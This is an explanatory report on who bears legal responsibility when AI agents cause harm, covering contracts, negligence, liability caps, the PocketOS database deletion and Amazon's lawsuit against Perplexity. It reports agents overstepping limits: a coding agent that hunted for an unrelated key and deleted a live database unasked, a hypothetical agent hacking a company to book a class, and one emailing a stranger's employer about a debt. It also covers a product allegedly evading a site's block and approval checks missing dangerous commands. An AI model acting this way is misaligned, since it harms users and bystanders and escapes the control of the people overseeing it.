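# Accountability for AI agents sold through paid access: contracts, liability, identity checks, monitoring and prices

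## How paid access to a model works, and who is involved when an agent acts

Accountability for AI agents is about who is responsible when an AI system acting on someone's behalf makes a mistake that causes harm. An agent is an AI model with access to tools (email, a web browser, a company's database) that runs in a loop, taking actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and chase payments. The models mostly come from a few providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train them and charge for access by subscription or by the amount of use.

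The firm that uses an agent often has no dealings with the company that trained the model. There is usually at least one other business between them, and a person harmed by the agent may not have dealt with any of these companies.

### An email to the wrong person

A plumbing wholesaler with twelve employees has unpaid invoices and nobody with time to chase them. It pays a software company a monthly subscription for an agent that chases invoices. The software company is the builder because it makes the agent product, though it did not train the model inside it. The wholesaler is the deployer because it sets the agent to work and gives it permissions. The wholesaler's owner connects the agent to the firm's email account and ledger, and instructs it to recover everything more than sixty days overdue.

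The builder's software now puts together a request containing the owner's instruction, the builder's standing instructions, an extract from the ledger and a list of tools the model may call. It sends the request through an API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's software to a model running on the provider's computers. It also sends an access key, a secret code that gives access to the builder's account. The provider counts the tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word) that go into and come out of the model, and bills the builder for them.

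*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes this cycle. The model returns words and tool instructions as text and keeps no memory of the exchange. The software around the model may or may not carry out the instructions. It then adds the result to the next request and sends it to the model.

In the wholesaler's case, the model's first reply is an instruction to look up the ledger entry of a customer who owes £4,100 and whose email address has stopped working. The second is an instruction to search the web for her name. The search returns a different woman with the same name, in another town, and the name of her employer. The third reply is an instruction to email that employer, stating that she has disappeared without paying a debt and asking for help to reach her. The builder's software passes the email to the wholesaler's mail account,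 which sends it at two in the morning. The woman, who has never bought anything from the wholesaler, is on probation in a new job and loses it. She is the third party, and has no contract with the provider, the builder or the deployer.

### Who could see it, and who could stop it

Five kinds of actor are enough to describe the wholesaler's position, but real chains can be longer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty lawyers, academics and company staff, some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to study who is responsible for what AI agents do. The annex to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists nine kinds of actor, including the makers of single tools, and what each controls.

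| Party | What it could see | What it could stop | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The text of requests and replies, and the builder's account | Replies that its safeguards catch; the builder's access as a whole | The builder, by the token |
| Cloud host, if the builder uses one | The same text, depending on the settings | The builder's access | The builder |
| Builder | Requests, replies and tool use | Any action, through the limits and approval steps it designs | The wholesaler, by subscription |
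| Deployer (the wholesaler) | The purpose, the ledger, the sent mail | Any action, by withholding a permission or switching the agent off | Its own customers |
| Third party | The email, once it had arrived | Nothing | Nobody |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that observes only what crosses its API. The provider cannot see the agent's actions in the world, its tools, or what the builder's software does to the text beforehand. Anthropic met these limits when it studied its own customers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. The researchers had no reliable way to join separate requests into one session, could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were executed, and believed that many apparent thefts of data were only tests. They could follow whole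 sessions in Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, because Anthropic is both provider and builder there, so the limits come more from how access is sold than from the model itself.

In the example, the provider received a few requests under the builder's key, perhaps mixed with those of a thousand other firms. The last exchange contained a name, an employer and a sum of money. A provider with a rule against telling employers about private debts could have enforced it using that text alone, but it could not have known that this was the wrong woman.

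A cloud host can further limit what the model's provider sees. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs copies of several providers' models in a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the providers have no access to the accounts where those copies run, or to customers' prompts and the replies. Under those terms, the provider would have seen nothing of the wholesaler's affairs. AWS has since added a setting that lets it keep the data and share it with the provider, and certain models require this setting, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Analysts at Securosis objected that this broke the promise that had led regulated firms to choose Bedrock. Customers can also choose zero retention, in which case AWS doesn't write requests or replies to lasting storage. This protects the privacy of the people in the ledger, but it also removes one of the few records that could later show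 how the email came about.

The deployer has the opposite problem. The owner knew exactly what the agent was for but could not examine the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds this split throughout the supply chain. The company that trains a model knows its limits and common failures but not its uses, while the eventual user knows the use but may never hear of the failures. The paper gives three reasons why this knowledge is not shared: companies keep it confidential, they do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk appears only once the parts are combined. The third reason applies to the wholesaler's case, since a model that works around obstacles, a web search tool and a ledger with a dead email address are each fairly harmless on their own. Asking the model afterwards why it acted would not help much either because, as the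 IMDA group noted, its explanation is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the action.

The woman at least has the wholesaler's address at the top of the email, which many victims would not have. Chocron and colleagues point out that someone harmed by an agent sees the harm but has no evidence that identifies the provider, the session or the account behind it. They accept that investigators can trace these in a single case, using platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they worry about the number of cases, because one operator can run many agents at once.

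### From an answer to an action

If the wholesaler had used an ordinary chatbot, the same accusation would have appeared on a screen as a draft, and an employee would have had to find the employer's address, paste in the text and send it. Reed and colleagues hold that the user's responsibility does not change as long as the system only analyses and presents information, because a person, at least in theory, still makes the decision. An agent can act without that decision. In their account, the user still chooses the goal, but the agent chooses the means. Here the owner chose to recover debts, and the agent chose to do so by writing to someone's employer.

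A sent email can't be taken back either. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. That low average is less reassuring for an agent that chases invoices, because its whole job is sending email.

"Without human intervention" covers a wide range. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grade agents by the role left to the user:

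- As an operator, the owner directs every step.
- As a collaborator, the owner plans and drafts together with the agent and can take over at any point.
- As a consultant, the owner answers questions while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the owner hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or meets a condition fixed in advance, such as a message to somebody who is not in the ledger.
- As an observer, the owner can read the log and press an off switch.

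*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the scale and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. The email could have gone out unread if the owner had been an observer, or if the owner had been an approver but the conditions requiring approval did not mention strangers.

Human approval may provide little protection even where it is required. By default, Claude Code used to require users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of requests. Anthropic then commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and a plainly dangerous command replaced one permission request in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty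 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default in place of user approval. The testers may have cared less than people working on their own projects would, and Anthropic had an interest in justifying its product decision. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, finds it entirely believable that people tire of reviewing requests, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

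People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In its earlier study, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and it treats such figures as upper bounds.

### What the law has to work with

The woman cannot sue the agent. An article in the Solicitors Journal explains that only a legal person can owe duties, be a defendant or pay damages. A legal person is a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises. The law lets a company own property, and a court can order it to pay out of that property. An AI system owns nothing, so she could not collect any money from it even if a court ruled in her favour.

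Courts therefore look to the person or company behind the software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, trading programs had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, and held the trades binding. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to see how it would work for the wholesaler's agent, since no programmer anticipated the email. The IMDA group left the question open.

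The first legal tool is contract. The wholesaler has an agreement with the builder, and the builder has one with the provider or the host. These agreements divide losses among those who signed them. Under a rule called privity, outsiders generally cannot enforce them. The woman signed neither agreement, so they give her no claim.

Without a contract, her main route is negligence, which is liability for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. She would have to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The IMDA group stressed that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the way it came about. A firm that lets software write to people about their debts can foresee damage to the wrong person, even if it never imagined an email to an employer.

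In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, published a non-binding statement on how these rules apply, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the taskforce thinks a careless user is likely to be liable, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, while the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. That would expose the wholesaler and the builder to liability much more than the provider. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks a developer's exposure grows with what its system can do without human input. It is unclear how the two ideas combine for a general-purpose model that its provider sells for running agents,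 and few AI cases of any kind have reached the courts.

Because the email was false and damaging, she could also try suing for defamation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the test in the English statement is whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A firm is more likely to meet that test if a person reviews the text before it is sent. This gives firms an unwelcome reason not to read their agents' emails, though a firm that never reads them could be accused of negligence.

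If an agent causes harm even though every party took reasonable care, the victims cannot recover damages for negligence. The IMDA group imagined a personal assistant agent whose owner has told it to ask her before any high-impact step. She tells it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent finds that the document with her details is offline, infers that she is asleep, and hacks the company that stores the document, which leaks other people's data. The group thought it possible that every party in this example had taken reasonable care.

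Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. Its classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, concerned a reservoir that burst into a neighbour's mine. Supporters in the group liked that victims would not have to trace a fault through an opaque system. Opponents replied that the rule treats a company that tested its agent the same as one that did not, and some doubted that agents should be classed as dangerous things.

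Product liability is strict liability for defective products. In the UK it probably does not cover pure software at present. A new EU directive expressly covers software, and member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

The remaining tool is the law of agency. Its name is confusing because an agent in law is a person whom somebody else, the principal, authorises to act for them. The principal answers for what the agent does within that authority. Under a related rule, vicarious liability, employers answer for their employees even when the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya reports that the English lawyers reject treating the wholesaler's software as an employee, because one can be vicariously liable only for another legal person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, argues that a court is likely to treat the system as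 the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound. It adds that a deployer that can configure, constrain and shut down the agent probably has enough control to be compared to an employer. If the wholesaler answers for the agent as for an employee, the woman need not prove that the owner was careless, but she probably must if the agent is only a tool.

Burgess would place final responsibility with the agent's owner, whatever the label, because whoever receives a model's output is free to refuse it. This is partly right, but the wholesaler could refuse only what the builder let it see. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns of this problem, saying that software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto users who lack practical control.

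The builder could have prevented the email with one rule against writing to addresses outside the ledger. The wholesaler could have prevented it by switching off web search, and the provider perhaps by training the model not to report debts to employers. The incidents, lawsuits and laws of 2025 and 2026 raise the same two questions of which real companies could have prevented the harm and which ones a court or a contract can make pay for it.

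## A coding agent deletes a company's database: what the contracts say

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells car rental firms software for managing reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore the provider, Cursor's maker the builder and PocketOS the deployer. A fourth company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's data but had no part in running the model. Any of the four could have made the loss less likely. If the data had stayed lost, who paid would have depended largely on the contracts between them.

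### Nine seconds

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, gives the company's side. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway's servers. It searched for an access key that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete disks.

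The agent sent Railway one request. Railway's software accepted the key and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. This erased the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and the backups stored with it. According to Crane, it took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored copy, although the payment company was still billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

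The deleted data was recoverable. In a post of 27 April, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, Crane reported that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's public reply, confirms that PocketOS recovered all of it. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. The harm was therefore limited to a few days of disruption and a great deal of manual work.

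Much of the press attention went to what Crane calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. The IMDA group warned that such an explanation may not match what produced the action. The rule the agent quoted is also narrower than the confession suggests. It forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a disk at a cloud host is not a git command. Crane says the agent also had safety rules written for his project. The deletion was plainly outside the agent's task, but anyone suing over a broken rule would need a rule that covered the act.

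### What each company could have done

Railway could probably have guarded against the mistake more easily than the other parties. It already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, in case the customer changed their mind, but deletions requested through its API took effect at once. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. That delay would have made the agent's mistake easy to undo, and it would protect equally well against errors by a tired employee or a faulty script.

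Crane and Railway disagree about the keys. Crane writes that every Railway key carries full authority and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's key had the widest access. He concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts can be mostly true, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where an ordinary key works, while Crane also wanted limits on what a key can do, for example a key that can change domains but not delete disks. A key limited to staging would probably have been enough here.

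PocketOS could have kept the key out of any file the agent could read, and kept a recent copy of its data somewhere else. Railway's documentation recommends three layers of protection for a production database, including an export that customers make themselves and can store with another company. Crane objects, with some justification, that a snapshot stored on the same disk as the original is hardly a backup. But Railway did warn in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and a weekly export would have cut the gap in his records from three months to a few days.

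Cursor could have blocked the command in its software, outside the model. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails "can stop" actions that would destroy a production environment. He reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. He complains that written instructions only advise a model, and that something else has to enforce them. An approval request before the command might have helped, although the testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through.

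Anthropic could have trained a model that stops and asks when a credential fails, instead of looking for another one. This is the only one of the four precautions that would protect customers of every builder and every host. But a model that stops more often is less useful for the long unattended tasks that people buy agents for. Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model on the market. He left the question of the model maker's responsibility for a later post.

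Markus Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), an essay by a business commentator, distinguishes between an agent's instructions and its access. The agent exceeded its instructions but not its access, and access usually determines how much damage is possible. On these facts, Railway and PocketOS controlled the access, while Cursor and Anthropic had more influence over the agent's behaviour.

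### What PocketOS could have recovered

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. If the data had never come back, a contract claim would have faced several obstacles.

PocketOS would first have to show that somebody broke a promise. Software companies usually disclaim warranties, which are promises about how well a product works, and supply it "as is". Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms did this, and left customers to judge when a person should review the model's output. Railway could also point out that it received a request with a valid key and carried it out, as it would have done for any program. Cloud contracts commonly make the customer responsible for whatever happens under its account. AWS's 2025 customer agreement did so whether or not the customer had authorised the activity, unless AWS's own breach caused it, and also made customers responsible for backing up their data.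 PocketOS's host was Railway, not AWS, but the AWS clause shows how a contract can cover agents without mentioning them, by treating an agent that uses a customer's key as the customer.

The contract may then exclude the kind of loss that PocketOS suffered. Anthropic's 2025 terms ruled out damages for lost profits, revenue and data, which are most of what a company loses when an agent deletes its database.

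Last comes the liability cap, the most that one side can owe the other. Anthropic's 2025 terms set it at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and AWS used nearly the same formula, counting only fees for the service at fault. The most a customer can recover under such a contract is:

recovery = the smaller of (loss that the contract does not exclude) and (fees paid in the previous twelve months)

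To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose PocketOS had lost $150,000: $20,000 in staff time, $50,000 in refunds to rental firms and $80,000 in subscriptions from firms that left. Suppose also that it paid Railway $500 a month and Cursor $200 a month, and that both contracts excluded lost revenue and used the twelve-month cap.

| | Railway | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss claimed | $150,000 | $150,000 |
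| Left after excluding lost subscriptions | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Fees paid in the previous twelve months | $6,000 | $2,400 |
| Most that PocketOS could recover | $6,000 | $2,400 |

Even if PocketOS won both cases outright, it would receive $8,400, or 5.6% of its loss, and would bear the other $141,600. Legal fees would probably exceed the award. The exclusion hardly matters in this example because the caps are so low.

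Anthropic is missing from the table because a customer that gets the model through Cursor normally has no contract with Anthropic for that use. Cursor does have a contract with Anthropic, and a builder of its size may pay a provider many millions of dollars a year, so a cap of twelve months' fees would allow a large claim. But Cursor could claim only for its own loss, which in this example is the $2,400 it paid to PocketOS, so the low cap in the customer's contract also limits what companies further up the chain would owe.

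An indemnity would not have filled the gap. It is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim against that party. Anthropic's 2025 terms promised to defend paying customers against claims that their use of the model or its output infringed intellectual property. Customers promised to cover Anthropic against claims arising from use that broke its rules. Neither promise applies when an agent deletes its own user's data.

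### Usage policies and suspension

A usage policy is the provider's list of what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic revised its policy in 2025 to address agents, adding explicit rules against using its models to compromise computers and networks and publishing examples of prohibited agent uses. The policy also requires human review in some sensitive fields, such as legal and financial advice to consumers. Rules of this kind would not have stopped PocketOS, which was maintaining its own software with its own accounts. They govern what customers use a model for much more than how carefully customers handle permissions, which was the problem here.

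The usual penalty for breaking a usage policy is suspension. Anthropic could suspend Cursor's account, but that would cut off all of Cursor's other users from Claude. Cursor could suspend PocketOS, and Railway could cancel the key. None of them could have done so within nine seconds, and suspension would not have restored any bookings. Suspension is more useful against deliberate and repeated abuse because it stops the next attempt, although a suspended customer may be able to open another account under a new name unless the provider checks identities. Suspension can also halt both a company's development work and its products if they depend on one model.

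### The rental firms and their customers

The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS but, as far as this software was concerned, not with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. The people waiting at the counters had contracts only with the rental firms. Privity prevents a rental firm from relying on any promise that Cursor made to PocketOS, but a cap in Cursor's terms could not limit a claim by a firm that never accepted them either. (A website that an agent visits may have terms of its own, which raises a separate dispute about whose permission counts.)

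In theory, then, a rental firm could sue Railway or Cursor for negligence without any cap on damages. But English and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, such as lost bookings, when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged their property. Realistically, the rental firm would have to claim against PocketOS, and the rental firm's customers would have to claim against the rental firm.

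The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as the deployer, although it was also the first victim. If its contracts with the rental firms did not cap its liability, PocketOS would owe them their full losses while recovering only a few thousand dollars from its suppliers. If the contracts did have a cap, the rental firms, which knew nothing about the agent, would bear any losses above it. With a cap of twelve months' fees, a firm paying PocketOS $300 a month could recover at most $3,600, even if it lost more because of that Saturday.

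### Ferguson's remarks

These caps also don't bind government agencies that enforce consumer law. In the United States, this is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Brinsa reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. According to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) likewise reports his position as being that giving software the power to act does not make the software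 responsible.

Ferguson thought regulators should find out whether product liability and consumer protection law are insufficient before anyone writes new laws, and he was wary of letting the largest AI companies design their own regulation. He also argued that when AI companies have said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it did what it had been told.

The PocketOS case does not fit that claim well. By Crane's account, nobody told the agent to delete the volume, and a log of his instructions would show a routine task. Ferguson's conclusion still holds if "told" is replaced by "allowed", because the agent had no authority of its own and every permission it used came from a person or a company. That is enough to reject the excuse that the software did it. But saying "the company is responsible" does not settle how PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic should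 divide the loss.

His record suggests how he might divide it. In September 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Brinsa summarises his view this way: the maker of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. The FTC, by then under his leadership, set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. But on the day of his Rytr dissent, he also supported the case against DoNotPay, a company accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

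Under this approach, Anthropic would face little risk in the PocketOS case merely because its model could send a destructive command. The FTC would look harder at what Cursor said about its guardrails and what Railway said about its backups, and Crane complains about both. A lawyer for Cursor would point out that the company wrote "can stop", not "will stop". A disclaimer deep in the terms would not necessarily protect a company whose headline claim was misleading.

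Brinsa notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law and that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports them. An FTC case might not have compensated PocketOS for the weekend's disruption either. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main route for recovering victims' money directly through the federal courts, so its orders often change future conduct without compensating anyone. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed an investigation. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it reportedly covers the companies' safety controls for agents. He expects businesses to need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. PocketOS's log would have shown that the agent had careful instructions but also a key with unrestricted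 access.

### Are contracts enough between businesses?

There is a good argument for leaving such losses to contract. PocketOS knew what its database was worth, and neither Cursor nor Railway did. A host that had to pay the full value of every customer's lost data would have to charge a hobbyist and a hospital very different prices, or refuse one of them. If its liability is capped, it can charge both the same low price, and the customer with more at stake can buy insurance or keep an extra copy. PocketOS could have made that copy for far less than $150,000. Companies also have reasons to behave well that do not depend on damages. Railway recovered the data and changed its API within days, without a court order. Crane had been warning other customers about the company, but two days later, by 27 April, was praising its service and offering to help improve it.

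But PocketOS's rights seem to have had little to do with that recovery. Crane had a public audience, and Railway's leadership was answering him on X. A later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in a support thread (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*) after deleting production data by mistake. An early reply said Railway could do nothing without manual or scheduled backups. The customer then cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same treatment. The two deletions were technically different, so the same rescue may not have been possible. Even so, a company planning its finances cannot rely on a remedy that depends on the host's goodwill.

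A small customer usually can't bargain for better terms either. A bank may negotiate a higher liability cap, a right to inspect security and a named person to call at night. A company paying a few hundred dollars a month accepts standard terms on a web page, and if rival hosts and builders offer similar terms, it gains little by leaving. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a court to disregard an unreasonable limit on liability in one business's standard terms with another, and the court can consider their relative bargaining power. American courts are generally less willing to set aside a clear cap for a business, though many will not enforce one in cases of fraud or gross negligence.

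In the PocketOS case, the customer's lack of information is a bigger problem than its lack of bargaining power. The argument for liability caps assumes that customers can see the risk they are accepting. Crane says he would never have stored the key if he had known what it could do, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's design did not make this obvious. Contract works tolerably well for the missing export, because PocketOS could have known that it had no recent copy elsewhere. It works badly for the key, because Railway understood the danger and could have removed it with a delay it had already built, but under a twelve-month cap it would have risked only a year of one small customer's fees by doing nothing. Whether the law should make companies higher up the chain bear more of the loss is therefore a question about incentives as much as fairness. The rental firms have the strongest reason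 to raise it, because they had no say in any of these contracts.

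## Amazon against Perplexity: can a website refuse a customer's agent?

A shopping agent working in a customer's Amazon account has the customer's login and instructions, unlike PocketOS's agent, which used a key nobody had meant to give it. But Amazon may not want the shopping agent there. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such an agent. As of December 2026, Amazon can still block the agent and forbid customers to use it, but has failed to stop Perplexity under computer hacking laws.

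The agent is the Assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. A customer might ask it to find a cheaper kettle and buy it. Comet sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's description in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI lawsuits. Comet then carries out these instructions on the customer's computer. Perplexity is therefore the builder and the customer is the deployer. Amazon owns the site where the agent acts and has a contract with the customer.

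### From a warning to an injunction

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep Perplexity's AI products out of its store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon's complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier, according to the summary in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November.

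Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and on a somewhat broader Californian equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It also had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

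On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She thought Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from those accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the order also required Perplexity to delete the customer data the agents had collected there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order a week later, and according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) it never took effect.

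### Whose permission counts?

Amazon argues that its computers belong to it, so a customer cannot give another company access to them. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that on appeal Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law. Amazon also complains that Comet's requests look like ordinary browsing and that private account information goes to Perplexity's servers. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argues that applications buying on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compares them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to travel agencies, which deal with airlines. Stolen accounts and disputed orders are also harder for a retailer to handle if it cannot tell whether a person or a program placed the order.

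Perplexity argues in its April brief that a customer's agent directed to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The company says that login details stay on the customer's computer. It also accuses Amazon of stifling competition to promote Amazon's own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon's competing tools include Rufus, which recommends products and manages carts, and Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands inside Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

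Perplexity is probably right that money is part of Amazon's motive, because Amazon has objected that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages. But a shop can still be entitled to make a rule for commercial reasons.

Neither side's comparison fits very well. A delivery app runs its own ordering service, whereas Comet works inside an account the customer already has. An ordinary browser does not send its maker pictures of the page and wait for instructions on where to click. Stockopedia reports that at the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers.

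### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main passages. The CFAA penalises "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." They reasoned that the customer uses the tool on their own computer, so the customer accesses Amazon and Perplexity does not. This distinguished Perplexity from Power Ventures. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

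The CFAA creates crimes as well as grounds for lawsuits, so the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

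The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had supported Perplexity in court together with Mozilla and others. EFF calls the result legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. That fairly describes who starts the task and whose computer contacts Amazon, but it is less accurate about who chooses each click. The court accepted that the Assistant cannot work without instructions from Perplexity's servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, expects later courts to look closely at how much a builder does for its users. He thinks that beyond some unclear line the builder becomes the legally relevant actor, and he recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs in a browser on the builder's own servers.

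The ruling does not settle who pays when an agent does damage. The judges expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the judges confined their ruling to the facts before them.

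### Website terms as a control on agents

Constantin says Amazon's new approach relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The Ninth Circuit allowed for this, noting that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users." A website's terms apply whichever model the customer's agent runs on, unlike a model provider's usage policy.

In 2025 Amazon's Conditions of Use prohibited "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools," as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. It is debatable whether that covers a program that buys a product for a customer. Lawyers at Cooley suggested that websites wanting to keep agents out of accounts say so explicitly in their terms.

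Even a clear term would be awkward to enforce. Amazon could close a customer's account, but it would then lose the customer, and it would gain little by suing customers for shopping through an agent. To win a contract claim against Perplexity, it would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms. It could instead argue that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break them. According to Goldman, strict enforcement of such terms would force people to check the rules of every site they visit or risk serious liability, but without it, a site that has plainly refused an agent would have little legal help in keeping it out.

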